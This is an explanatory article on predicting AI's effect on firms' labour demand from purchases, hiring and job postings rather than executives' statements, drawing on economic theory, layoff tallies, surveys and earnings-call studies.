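# Forecasting AI automation from what companies buy and whom they hire, rather than from what they say

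## How AI changes a firm's demand for workers, and what an outsider can observe

Companies that adopt artificial intelligence (AI) often tell the public that it helps their staff and replaces nobody, and some give investors a different account. Forecasters can check these statements against what a company pays AI vendors, which contracts it renews, how many jobs it advertises and how many people it hires. Each of these is a signal, meaning an observable statement or action that helps predict a later change in a firm's demand for labour. Several signals come from procurement, the process by which an organisation evaluates, contracts for and pays for goods and services.

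### Substitution and augmentation

Labour substitution is AI doing work that a firm would otherwise have paid people to do. For example, an insurer may install AI software to settle simple claims and therefore not advertise ten clerical jobs it had planned. This is substitution even if the insurer keeps all its existing clerks. Augmentation is AI helping workers produce more while they keep their jobs, as when a clerk who used to settle ten claims a day settles twelve with the software.

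Public debate tends to treat substitution as bad news for employment and augmentation as good news. For the number of jobs the two are not opposites. An accounting identity from Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, a study of hiring after software contract reviews, shows why:

L = mT / a

Here L is the labour a firm needs in a particular job, T is the total work the firm has to get done, m is the share of that work it gives to the job, and a is output per worker. The formula is true by definition, so it predicts nothing by itself, but it shows where a change in employment can come from.

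Suppose AI makes each member of a 100-person team 25% more productive, while the firm's total work grows by 15% and the team's share of it stays the same. The firm then needs only 92 people on the team (100 × 1.15/1.25), and it can truthfully describe all 92 as augmented. It would have needed 25% more work to keep all 100 busy, and with 40% more it would have had to hire another twelve.

AI can also reduce productivity. The time staff spend checking and repairing its output lowers a, so the firm needs more people for the same work.

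The share m changes when work moves between groups. Raymond and Dillon give the example of senior engineers who use a coding assistant to write code they once delegated to juniors. Their version of the identity divides work among employees only, but AI can be given a share too, so that the formula also covers substitution. If junior staff did 40% of a firm's work and AI takes over a quarter of that, m drops from 0.40 to 0.30 and the firm needs 25% fewer juniors, unless T grows.

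Whether T grows depends largely on customers. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) gives the example of an electrician who swaps a hand tool for an electric cable stripper. Jobs take less time, and the price of an installation tends to fall. Electricians gain if customers respond by ordering much more cabling, but may not if customers order only a little more. Such tools, in the paper's words, "are not guaranteed to boost labor demand or earnings".

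*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) distinguishes two effects of technology on the demand for labour. The displacement effect occurs when machines take over tasks that people used to do, and it may reduce the demand for labour even while productivity rises. The reinstatement effect occurs when technology creates new tasks for people, which the paper argues always raises the demand for labour. Data science is an example of such new work. US statistical agencies did not recognise it as an occupation until 2018, and by 2024 the country had 246,000 data scientists.

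There is some evidence on how these forces net out inside firms. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, used résumés and job postings from 2010 to 2023 to work out which AI applications each firm ran and which tasks those applications resembled. They found that it matters how the overlap spreads across a job:

- An occupation whose tasks overlapped more with AI on average lost ground. One standard deviation more overlap cut its share of the firm's employment by about 14%.
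- An occupation in which AI overlapped heavily with some tasks and hardly at all with others did better. One standard deviation more of this unevenness raised its share by about 8%, since workers could shift their effort to the tasks that AI left alone.

Firms that used AI also grew, which increased hiring across occupations, and the overall effect on employment was small. Most of the period studied predates generative AI, so the size of these effects may not carry over to current systems. Still, the finding shows that AI can strongly substitute for workers in some tasks while a firm's total employment barely changes.

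Headcount also doesn't fully measure how workers fare. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a tool that guides untrained people through aircraft maintenance. Airlines might then employ more technicians at lower pay, because the expertise that technicians were paid for would no longer be scarce.

### Stocks and flows

Headcount is a stock, the number of people a firm employs at a given moment. Hiring and separations are flows, the numbers of people who join and leave over a period. Separations include all departures, voluntary or not. Headcount at the end of a year equals headcount at the start plus hires minus separations.

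If a firm with 1,000 staff loses 20 people and hires 20 each month, its headcount stays steady. If management then cuts hiring by 30%, to 14 a month, and 20 people keep leaving, the firm shrinks by six a month. After a year it has 928 staff, a fall of 7.2%. A newspaper looking for layoffs would find none, and the firm could deny having replaced anybody.

A more realistic assumption is that 2% of current staff leave each month, so departures fall as the firm shrinks. The firm then loses about 65 people in the first year and keeps shrinking until departures match its 14 hires a month, which happens at 700 staff. The 30% cut in hiring eventually reduces headcount by 30%, though getting halfway there takes nearly three years.

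A fall in departures can also hide a fall in hiring. When many employers cut hiring at once, staff have fewer places to go, so fewer leave. If monthly departures at the same firm drop from 20 to 15 while hires drop to 14, headcount falls by only one a month. An annual headcount figure would barely show the large drop in the firm's demand for new people, though job seekers would notice it immediately. Hiring therefore usually shows a change earlier than headcount does, but it is also noisier, because firms cut hiring for many reasons unrelated to AI.

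### From pitch to headcount

A large company tends to adopt AI in several steps. As Raymond and Dillon describe, its employees usually cannot install software on their own, because legal, security and procurement staff must first vet the vendor, check how it protects the company's data, and negotiate terms and price. Any effect on staffing comes later, and different people can see different stages of this process.

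| Stage | What the firm does | Who can see it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Hears a vendor's offer and the savings it promises | The vendor and a few managers; outsiders see only public marketing |
| Pilot | Tries the product with one team | The team and the vendor; outsiders only if one side announces it |
| Contract | Signs and begins to pay | The vendor and payment processors, within weeks; the public sometimes, if the buyer is a government body |
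| Rollout | Gives staff access and reorganises work | Staff at once; the vendor through licence and usage records |
| Fewer openings | Advertises fewer jobs | Anyone who counts online postings, within days or weeks |
| Fewer hires | Takes on fewer people | Payroll processors within about a month; users of online professional profiles once people update them |
| Smaller headcount | Lets departures exceed hires | Investors, often only once a year, in annual reports |
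| Layoffs, perhaps | Dismisses staff | Staff; for large US cuts, also the public, through WARN notices |

A WARN notice announces a mass layoff or plant closure in advance. US federal and state law requires larger employers to give one, typically 60 days ahead under the federal rule.

The stages that would give a forecaster the most warning are mostly private, and the public ones come late. By the time an annual report shows a smaller workforce, the decision behind it may be two years old. Job postings are the main exception, because they appear fairly early and anyone can read them. But postings don't show the jobs a firm decides not to advertise, so an analyst has to infer those by comparing the firm's postings with the number it would normally have advertised.

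This order is typical, but not every firm follows it. Many pilots never lead to a contract, and a contract may lead to software that few people use. Managers who expect AI tools to work may also freeze hiring before any do. Raymond and Dillon acknowledge that short-run hiring data cannot show whether firms are responding to real productivity gains or to managers' beliefs about AI. A firm that acted on a mistaken belief may have to start hiring again.

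### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a claim cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, it binds nobody and it cannot be verified. A chief executive's remark that AI will support the staff usually qualifies. Such talk can still be informative, to the extent that what the speaker wants the listener to believe varies with the truth. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates this with an employer and a job applicant, Sally, who alone knows how able she is. If Sally would be bored in an easy job when able and overwhelmed in a hard one when not, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If the hard job pays so well that she wants it regardless, she will claim to be able whether or not she is, and the employer learns nothing from the claim.

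Most real cases fall between the two. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a speaker with a moderate incentive to mislead can still communicate by being vague, revealing only which of several ranges contains the truth. The closer the two sides' preferences, the more the listener can learn.

A small calculation along the same lines shows roughly how vague a firm's statements would be. Suppose a firm knows what percentage of a department's work AI will take over. To an outsider, every figure from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and the firm would like the outsider to believe a figure ten points below the truth. A precise announcement would fail, because the outsider would add ten points back and the firm would then understate by more. But the firm can still credibly say "a little" for anything under 70% and "a lot" for anything over. On hearing "a little",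 the outsider guesses 35%, the middle of that range, and on hearing "a lot", 85%. A firm whose true figure is 70% would like the outsider to believe 60%, which is halfway between those guesses, so it does not care which statement it makes. Firms below 70% prefer "a little" and firms above prefer "a lot". Both statements are true, but "a little" could still mean that AI will take over two thirds of the work. If the firm wanted to understate by 25 points or more, even these two statements would not be credible, and the outsider would learn nothing.

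Companies also speak to several audiences at once. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, consider a firm that wants bond raters to think it profitable and its union to think it poor. Neither audience should believe what the firm tells it in private. If both hear the same announcement, the firm's incentives to overstate and understate its profits may cancel, which makes honesty its best course. They call this mutual discipline. In the opposite case, which they call subversion, a strong motive to mislead one audience keeps the other from trusting a public statement that it could have trusted in private. Investors and employees hearing about AI are in a similar position to the raters and the union. A company that can address them separately avoids the discipline of a shared announcement.

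Some statements can be checked. Economic theory treats these separately, as verifiable disclosure, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* gives the usual assumption that speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. A headcount figure in an annual report fits this assumption fairly well, because falsifying it would invite legal trouble, but a company may be free to leave out which occupations shrank.

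The cost of an action is not enough by itself to make it more reliable evidence than words. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) models employers who cannot observe how productive applicants are and so set wages by education. Suppose some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, and a unit of education costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group 0.5, with time and effort counted in money. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. Getting 1.5 units would leave a less productive applicant with 0.5 and a more productive one with 1.25, while either would get 1 without studying, so only the more productive applicants study. Education separates the groups only because it costs one of them less. If it cost both the same, they would make the same choice and employers could not tell them apart.

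Spence also observed that people who get an education need not think of themselves as sending a signal. Similarly, a firm that pays for software because it expects the software to be worth the money is not trying to persuade anyone, which is a large part of why a payment record can be more trustworthy than a speech. A purchase that the firm announces in a press release deserves more suspicion because the firm then has an audience to persuade.

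### What a purchase leaves open

By Spence's test, buying an AI product separates firms that expect it to be useful from firms that do not, since only the former find it worth the price. The purchase is much weaker evidence of whether a firm plans to shrink or enlarge a team, because both kinds of firm may pay the vendor the same amount for the same licences.

Two companies with 100 customer-service agents each might buy the same assistant and get the same 25% gain in productivity. One has a long queue of unanswered customers and a growing business, so its total work, T, rises by 40% and it needs 112 agents. The other has no queue and no growth, so it needs 80. An outsider could not tell the two apart from payment data alone and would need some evidence about T, such as the firm's order book or sales growth.

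An AI product's effect on a firm's demand for workers also depends on its design. Acemoglu and colleagues describe one tool that lets untrained people service aircraft and another that helps trained technicians with harder diagnoses and paperwork. A finance department might record both as maintenance software. A purchase is therefore better evidence that a firm's demand for labour is about to change than of whether it will rise or fall. To judge the direction, forecasters need other signals, such as which jobs the firm stops advertising.

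### Selection and difference-in-differences

To learn what a signal predicts, researchers compare adopters, the firms that meet a study's test for using AI, with other firms. These tests vary a good deal. Raymond and Dillon count any firm that holds at least one licence for GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Hampole and colleagues look for employees whose résumés show that they build AI applications for the firm, so a company can easily count as an adopter in one study but not in the other.

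Selection bias, which arises when firms that adopt AI already differed from the rest, is a serious problem here. Hampole and colleagues found that heavy users of AI were larger and more productive, paid more, and had faster growth in sales and employment. If adopters would have grown by 6% a year anyway and other firms by 2%, a simple comparison would overstate AI's effect on growth by four percentage points a year.

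The standard remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in affected firms with the change in unaffected or not-yet-affected ones. If adopters' hiring falls by 20% after they buy an AI tool, while other firms' hiring falls by 12% over the same months because the economy has slowed, the method attributes 12 percentage points of the adopters' decline to the economy and the remaining eight to the tool. Permanent differences between the groups, such as size, cancel out because the method compares each group with its own past.

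Difference-in-differences does not remove differences in trend between firms that adopt AI and firms that do not. It assumes that without AI both groups would have changed by the same amount, which is known as parallel trends. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before adoption, but they cannot observe what would have happened afterwards without AI. According to Raymond and Dillon, firms that later bought Copilot had already been hiring more people each month before it existed. If a firm hired unusually fast in a boom and then returned to normal just as it bought an AI tool, difference-in-differences would wrongly attribute the slowdown to the tool.

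Some researchers therefore look for an instrument, something that makes some firms more likely to adopt AI but doesn't otherwise affect their staffing. Hampole and colleagues used recruiting ties, because a firm that tends to hire from companies with a growing number of AI specialists will probably end up with more of them itself. This method gave a larger effect of AI on firm growth than the plain comparison did, which is evidence against the idea that selection alone explains why adopters grow. The estimate assumes that those ties are unrelated to a firm's prospects in any other way, which is hard to prove.

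The comparison firms may also be affected, because adopters may win customers from rivals that do not use AI. If five jobs move from a competitor to an adopter, the difference-in-differences estimate is a gain of ten jobs, even though total employment has not changed.

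## What executives say about AI and jobs, and to whom

Executives who talk about AI and jobs usually have investors and employees listening at once. Investors want proof that AI spending is paying off, and a smaller payroll looks like proof, while employees want assurance that nobody plans to replace them. According to Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (August 2026), chief executives used to describe AI's progress in terms of the workers it could replace, but became more careful about linking it to job cuts as economic worries grew.

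Another observer saw the opposite change in the same month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly count of announced job cuts. In its *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026), Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said companies had swung from hedging about AI to citing it aggressively. Both accounts may be right about different companies, since each company must decide which audience matters more to it at the time.

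### What executives gain and lose by naming AI

Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, argued in January 2026 that executives blame AI for layoffs because it sounds better to investors than weak demand or past over-hiring. *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported this argument and a warning from Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, who described research on "phantom layoffs", which companies announced to raise their share price but never carried out. Investors eventually noticed, so share prices stopped rising on such news. The theory of cheap talk would predict this response once listeners learn that the speaker gains from a claim whether or not it is true.

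Investors also seem to reward companies little for linking job cuts to AI. A Financial Times analysis, which The Irish Times carried in 2026, looked at a year of such cuts. Share prices rose the next day after fewer than half of the announcements, and over the following 30 trading days the companies did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq index. Mark Ma of the University of Pittsburgh and colleagues studied hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years. They found that the average share-price reaction to the layoffs was close to zero (Ma, 2026, *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*).

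These results do not show that citing AI hurts a company. Many of the firms in the news were software makers whose shares had already dropped in a sell-off prompted by AI, so they might have had a bad month anyway. Some companies have also done conspicuously well. Shares in Block, a payments company, jumped in February 2026 when it cut 4,000 workers and its co-founder Jack Dorsey credited AI tools. Other executives may hope to repeat that success, even though the typical company does not.

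The downside of linking AI to job cuts is easier to see. Ma's team found that comments about AI in employees' Glassdoor reviews were much more negative than the reviews as a whole. These comments became sharply more negative after a company announced layoffs due to AI. Axios cites an August 2026 poll by CBS News and YouGov in which 61% of US adults expected AI to leave most people with fewer economic opportunities, while 21% expected more. Politicians have responded to such worries, and a few states now ask employers to disclose in layoff notices any role AI played in the cuts. Andy Challenger expects regulation to make companies more guarded about what they say.

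A company trying to attract investors has a reason to exaggerate how much AI will replace workers, and one that fears losing its engineers has a reason to play it down. An outsider therefore cannot correct for the bias by adjusting every company's claims in the same direction.

### The boasts: Klarna and Salesforce

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, made one of the best-known claims. In a February 2024 press release, it said its new AI assistant, built with OpenAI, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month (Klarna, 2024). That was two thirds of its customer-service chats and, by its estimate, the work of 700 full-time agents. The company expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year. It had good reason to want investors to notice, because it had begun 2023 with steep losses and was reportedly considering a stock-market listing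 (Fortune, 2024).

The figure of 700 is an estimate of how many agents it would take to do the assistant's work, not a count of jobs cut. Divided among 700 agents, 2.3 million conversations a month come to about 155 per agent per working day, or one every three minutes. But Klarna also said customers had previously needed 11 minutes to resolve a query. Human agents could match the assistant only if they handled several chats at once or if much of those 11 minutes was waiting. Assuming a different pace would give a very different number of agents.

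In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company's headcount had fallen by about 40%, according to Sina's *瑞典金融科技公司Klarna：AI帮助公司员工人数缩减40%* (2026), a Chinese repost of the news. He attributed the fall to investment in AI and to normal staff departures during a hiring freeze. These causes are hard to separate, because a company can keep a hiring freeze going for longer if software can do the work of the people who leave.

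By early 2026 Klarna said its AI assistant did the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* by Sacra, an investment research site. But Siemiatkowski had said in mid-2025 that humans would provide a VIP service while AI handled easy questions, and later reports described Klarna recruiting agents from among its own customers, who could log in when demand rose. So the claim was fairly accurate for routine queries, though the company still found human support worth paying for. An analyst who looked only at headcount might miss some of that support if Klarna doesn't count on-demand agents as employees.

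Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, said in 2025 that AI had helped reduce its support headcount from 9,000 to about 5,000, "because I need less heads". The Irish Times also reports that the company cut 4,000 support positions that September. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, sees the cut as a sign that AI is already affecting customer service. She says boards increasingly order managers to automate such work because they regard it as a cost and it employs many people.

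A headcount is better evidence than an "equivalent", because staff and former staff would know if it were badly wrong. But Salesforce sells AI agents to other companies' support departments, so Benioff's account of its own savings also advertises its product. A drop of 4,000 in one department also does not show how many people left the company, since Salesforce could have moved some of them to other jobs. An outsider would need to know how many people changed departments, how many left, and whether contractors took over any of the work.

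Other executives have described plans more than results. When Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, cut about 700 jobs in May 2026, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, set out a plan to rebuild around smaller, "AI-native" teams. Cappelli advises reading such announcements closely, because the headline may blame AI when the companies often write only that they expect AI to cover the work. He says that these companies "hadn't done it" and are "just hoping."

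### The denials: Etsy, Patreon and Microsoft

Executives at three other companies that cut jobs in 2026 said the opposite. Kruti Patel Goyal, the chief executive of the online marketplace Etsy, said that its 220 job cuts "weren't driven by AI". Jack Conte of Patreon, a site where fans pay creators, said that its 20% job cut was not based on a belief that AI could replace humans. Amy Coleman, Microsoft's chief people officer, said that AI was not replacing the 4,800 roles the company had eliminated.

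Each of them added a qualification. Goyal said AI was changing the skills Etsy needs, Conte said it had "fundamentally transformed" how Patreon operates, and Coleman said it was changing how work gets done. An Etsy spokesperson told Axios that the company had deliberately chosen this framing to acknowledge both points.

All three denials could be true even if AI reduced the number of people these companies need. If a company's staff become more productive faster than its work grows, it needs fewer of them, but it can fairly say that no machine has taken over anybody's job. The denials could also be true if AI had nothing to do with the cuts. The companies' later actions, such as whether they soon advertise similar jobs again, would be better evidence.

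Companies can also cut jobs to pay for AI, without AI doing any of the work. The software company Atlassian said in March 2026 that cutting 1,600 roles would "self-fund further investment in AI", and Autodesk gave a similar reason for about 1,000 cuts in January. The Irish Times reported that Oracle cut 21,000 jobs in 2026 because of increased investment in AI. Some companies in Ma's study began dismissing staff before they spent heavily on AI, to free up the money. These cuts are "because of AI" in an ordinary sense, but they involve labour substitution only if AI later takes over the work.

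A former Oracle strategist told the Financial Times that managers had pressed employees to use AI tools and, in the strategist's view, were using the employees to train their own replacements. Oracle did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. The strategist is in a legal dispute with the company, and one such account is weak evidence of what its managers were planning.

Public relations advisers told Axios that companies should tell all audiences the same story, because town hall remarks leak and employees follow earnings calls. This resembles the mutual discipline that Farrell and Gibbons described, in which making one announcement to every audience keeps a speaker honest. But companies can also satisfy everybody by being vague. "AI is changing how we work" will reassure an employee who takes it to mean better tools and please an investor who takes it to mean lower costs.

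### Counting the reasons employers give

In 2023, Challenger, Gray & Christmas started recording AI as a separate reason for job cuts. Employers cited it for 112,713 cuts from January to July 2026, about 24% of all cuts announced. By the end of November, they had attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, or 21% of the total, compared with 54,694 a year earlier, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026).

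Challenger, Gray & Christmas tallies the reasons employers give for job cuts. It does not independently measure what caused each cut, as Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out. Two cases from July show how the firm classifies them. Visa announced a 7% reduction as part of an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work, and the firm counted those jobs under AI. Montefiore, a Bronx hospital system, cut 12 nursing positions after adopting software from Datavant. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI, which hospital leaders called misleading. Because Montefiore had not made clear which product it was using, the firm filed the 12 jobs under "Technological Update (possibly AI)".

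That category held 20,219 cuts in 2025 and just those 12 in the first seven months of 2026, so part of the rise in AI-attributed cuts may come from employers citing AI where they once cited technology. This cannot explain the whole rise, because even if all 20,219 had been counted under AI, the AI total for 2025 would have been about 75,000, and employers had attributed more cuts than that to AI well before the end of July 2026.

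The count has also risen and fallen too abruptly to be a good measure of what AI can do. The table combines the July report with November totals from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, and AI's 28% share of that month's cuts from Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). The figures for August to October were calculated by subtraction.

| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
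|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 5% |
| January–July 2026 | 112,713 | 477,033 | 24% |
| August–October 2026 | about 8,600 | about 140,200 | 6% |
| November 2026 | about 21,100 | 75,321 | 28% |

Employers attributed about 16,000 job cuts a month to AI until July, fewer than 3,000 a month in the autumn, and then about 21,000 in November. The figure fell even though AI systems had not become less capable. A few very large announcements can dominate a month's total, which may account for much of the swing. Some companies may also have become more reluctant to name AI as a cause, as the denials of that summer suggest. The published totals do not show how much each explanation contributed.

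The firm also counts announced cuts in full even when a company plans to spread them over several years. Andy Challenger said that in November consumer goods makers and insurers were tying AI and automation to long-term plans. Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, said that month that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Some of the jobs in the November total may therefore not be cut for years, and a company can change its plans before then.

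A tally of announcements leaves out people whom companies never hired. It also tends to miss layoffs where AI played a part but the employer denied it or didn't mention it. The tally can overstate how many jobs AI has already taken over while understating how far AI has reduced the demand for labour.

### The case that AI is an excuse

AI washing includes overstating how much AI a firm uses and blaming AI for job cuts that have other causes. Oxford Economics suspected that some companies were wrongly blaming AI to present layoffs as good news. It noted that employers had attributed nearly 55,000 job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2025, or 4.5% of the total, and four times as many to market and economic conditions. By comparison, between 1.5 million and 1.8 million US workers lose their jobs in a typical month.

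The first of those comparisons soon went out of date, as AI's share more than quadrupled. The second still holds, because the 142,393 cuts announced by November 2026 average about 13,000 a month, less than 1% of monthly job losses.

Oxford Economics also proposed using productivity as a test. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per remaining worker should be growing faster, but the firm found that productivity growth had generally not accelerated. This is good evidence against mass replacement, but the test could easily miss replacement on a smaller scale. Suppose AI took over 500,000 of 125 million jobs in a year and total output stayed the same. Output per worker would rise by only 0.4%, which would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in productivity growth. The firm also accepted that gains from new technology often take years to appear.

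Other researchers share its doubts about the announcements. Carl-Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Financial Times that there was no compelling evidence that these firms were automating much work, and that many of the cuts were meant to impress investors. The Yale Budget Lab found rising layoffs in the US information sector, which includes technology and media, but could not link them directly to AI. *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) describes a Gartner survey in which 80% of companies reported workforce reductions, but the reductions did not correlate with higher returns. This is consistent with many companies cutting jobs for reasons other than AI, or in the hope of savings that had not arrived.

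Companies can use AI as an excuse for layoffs even if it is also reducing their hiring. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, does not find the big layoff announcements credible. But she thinks AI is enabling much of the decline in hiring, because staff can do a little more and companies have managed with fewer recruits. On this view, AI reduces employment more through jobs that are never advertised than through layoffs.

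### What executives tell researchers

Anonymous surveys remove much of the incentive to mislead. A finance chief who answers a central bank's survey knows that researchers will publish only averages, so the answer can't raise the company's share price or upset its staff. The answer may still be wrong, because executives can misjudge what AI has done or will do.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the largest such study, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Over the next three, they expected AI on average to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to reduce employment by 0.7%. These averages are roughly consistent, since employment equals output divided by productivity, and dividing 1.008 by 1.014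 gives a fall of about 0.6%.

Firms' expectations varied considerably around the average. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, shows that about 60% of firms expected no effect on employment. Around 15% expected a reduction of less than 5%, and about 5% expected a larger one. A little over 5% expected AI to add jobs.

About two thirds of the expected 0.7% reduction in jobs over three years would come from hiring fewer people, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*. A company with 1,000 staff would have seven fewer jobs, four or five of them lost through reduced hiring, and might never have a layoff to announce.

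Employees in the study expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. The gap between their forecast and the executives' is consistent with executives being more reassuring to staff than they are in private, but employees may also be more optimistic or know less about the company's plans.

Finance chiefs in the United States gave similar answers. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of nearly 750 corporate executives, conducted through a project that Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond. The researchers found that AI was raising labour productivity and that executives expected larger gains in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that 44% planned some AI-related job cuts. Extrapolated to the whole economy, the planned cuts would amount to 0.4% of jobs, or about 502,000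 in 2026, roughly half of them white-collar. The researchers also found that executives perceived larger productivity gains than their firms' results showed.

The forecast reduction of 502,000 jobs is about three and a half times the 142,393 cuts that employers had publicly attributed to AI by November. Reduced hiring might explain the difference. If it accounted for two thirds of the reduction, as in the four-country survey, about 167,000 jobs would be cut in other ways, which is fairly close to the number announced. The comparison is loose because the surveys covered different firms and periods and the 502,000 is a forecast, but it shows that a modest number of announced layoffs is compatible with a considerably larger fall in demand for labour.

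Commercial surveys give much more varied results, partly because they ask different questions. NDTV reported that 99% of executives in a survey by the consulting firm Mercer expected AI to cause at least some job losses within two years. A KPMG survey found that more US chief executives expected to hire than to fire because of AI, according to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026). These results can both be true, since a company that drops five clerks and adds ten engineers has had some job losses but has also grown. A question about the net change in headcount is more useful than either for forecasting total employment.

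AI may have led to more job cuts at large companies than at the average firm. S&P Global found that the share of large enterprises reporting AI-related job reductions was eight percentage points higher than the share reporting gains. It also found that 83% of the companies in its S&P Global 1200 index employed fewer people in January 2026 than a year earlier. This decline was much more widespread than the reported effect of AI, so S&P Global concluded that AI could not be the only cause.

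### How expectations compared with outcomes

In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount over the following year. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that a year later only 14% said it had done so, while two thirds reported little or no change. Yet the share expecting a reduction over the next year rose to 39%, while 43% expected little or no change and 10% an increase.

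If the same proportion of expected reductions happened again, about 17% of organisations would report one in 2027 (39 × 14/32). However, a single year of data is weak support for this correction. The percentages count organisations, not jobs, and one large employer could cut more jobs than many small ones combined. They also do not show whether the respondents who expected cuts later reported them. AI improved a great deal between the two surveys, so managers who expected cuts a year too early in 2025 may be more accurate now.

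## Earnings calls and company filings as data

Earnings calls and regulatory filings can be linked to specific companies and go back many years. Surveys, by contrast, depend on executives agreeing to answer, and outsiders rarely learn what a particular company replied. On an earnings call, managers present the quarter's results to investors and then take analysts' questions. US companies also file annual reports (Form 10-K), quarterly reports (10-Q) and notices of major events (8-K) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

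On earnings calls in early 2026, a quarter of S&P 500 companies mentioned at least one quantified effect of AI, up from 13% a year before, according to a Morgan Stanley analysis reported in Axios' *Corporate AI adoption is getting real* (2026). But much of what managers say about AI doesn't commit their companies to anything, so researchers have to separate statements about actual use from the rest before they can test whether the text predicts employment.

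### From a sentence to a signal

Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, started with the transcripts of 340,361 earnings calls. They turned these into a yes-or-no record of AI use for 13,331 listed firms in each quarter from 2010 to 2025. They worked in four steps:

1. A keyword search for 176 terms, from "machine learning" to the names of AI models, found 279,857 sentences.
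2. Two authors and an assistant each labelled a random sample of 500 of these sentences by hand and settled their disagreements together. Only 262 described a company that was really using or investing in AI. Among the rest were the remark that AI is "top of mind for everyone today" and a greeting to listeners from a company called SES AI.
3. The researchers tried three prompts on six OpenAI models and compared the answers with the hand labels. The model they chose, GPT-4.1-mini, reads a sentence with its neighbours and judges whether the company is currently deploying, piloting or investing in AI. It also gives a confidence score from 0 to 100. Plans more than three months away do not count.
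4. One positive sentence makes the whole quarter positive. A firm becomes an adopter once it has two positive quarters in a row, and it remains one from then on.

By this test 2,756 firms were adopters and 9,021 never had a positive quarter. The other 1,554 had only isolated ones.

The hand labels show that a keyword count alone would be wrong about half the time. *What Corporate AI Text Measures* (2026), a study of disclosures by 6,934 US public firms, similarly found that only 49% of its keyword matches contained a well-supported claim by the company about its own AI. A full classification raised this to 94%. In the early years most errors came from unrelated acronyms, and later most came from companies discussing somebody else's AI.

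Language models make mistakes too, and because one sentence is enough, each additional irrelevant sentence raises a firm's chance of a false positive. In Rice and Guerrini's tests, the chosen model found 92% of the genuine statements, but 17% of the sentences it accepted were false positives, which implies that it accepts about 21% of irrelevant sentences. If its errors are independent, a firm with five irrelevant sentences in a quarter has a 68% chance of a false positive (1 − 0.794⁵). Requiring an accepted sentence in each of two consecutive quarters reduces this chance to 47%. For a firm with only one irrelevant sentence a quarter, it reduces the chance from 21% to 4%. The two-quarter requirement therefore filters out stray remarks better than it filters out constant talk about AI.

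The definition of an adopter is also broad enough to include a company that sells AI features, even if none of its own staff use AI.

### Slower job growth at firms that report using AI

To reduce selection bias, Rice and Guerrini used 15 characteristics from the previous two years, such as size, profit margins, debt and past growth, to estimate how likely each firm was to adopt AI. They then paired each adopter with the firm in the same sector that never adopted AI and had the closest estimated likelihood. They compared the resulting 1,296 pairs using difference-in-differences.

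Before adoption, employment grew at similar rates at adopters and the companies matched to them. Over the next three years, it grew about one percentage point a year more slowly at the adopters. A company with 1,000 staff that would otherwise have added 30 people in a year would add about 20.

Matching makes a large difference to this result. An earlier version of the study, from March 2026, showed almost no effect on employment growth without matching (−0.2 points, not statistically significant) and an effect of −1.1 points with it. Rice and Guerrini think the unmatched comparison hid the effect because adopters were already growing faster. A sceptic could reply that the result depends on whether the matched firms are comparable in ways that accounts do not record.

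The effect varied with company size. Employment growth slowed by 1.9 points a year among the middle third of adopters by assets, but the estimates for the smallest third (0.7 points) and the largest (0.5) were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Rice and Guerrini suggest that large firms can adopt AI without measurable job cuts. Dumitru (2026) studied 2020 to 2024 reports from 300 of the world's largest companies and likewise found no material link between how often they discussed AI and short-term changes in their employment, revenue or profit.

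Executives' forecasts show the opposite pattern. According to the Atlanta Fed's *How might AI change the workplace?* (2026), companies on average expected AI to have almost no effect on their employment in 2026, but large ones expected a 0.8% reduction. Both findings could be correct if large firms are only now starting to cut jobs. The size categories may also differ, because a mid-sized listed company could count as large in a survey that includes small businesses.

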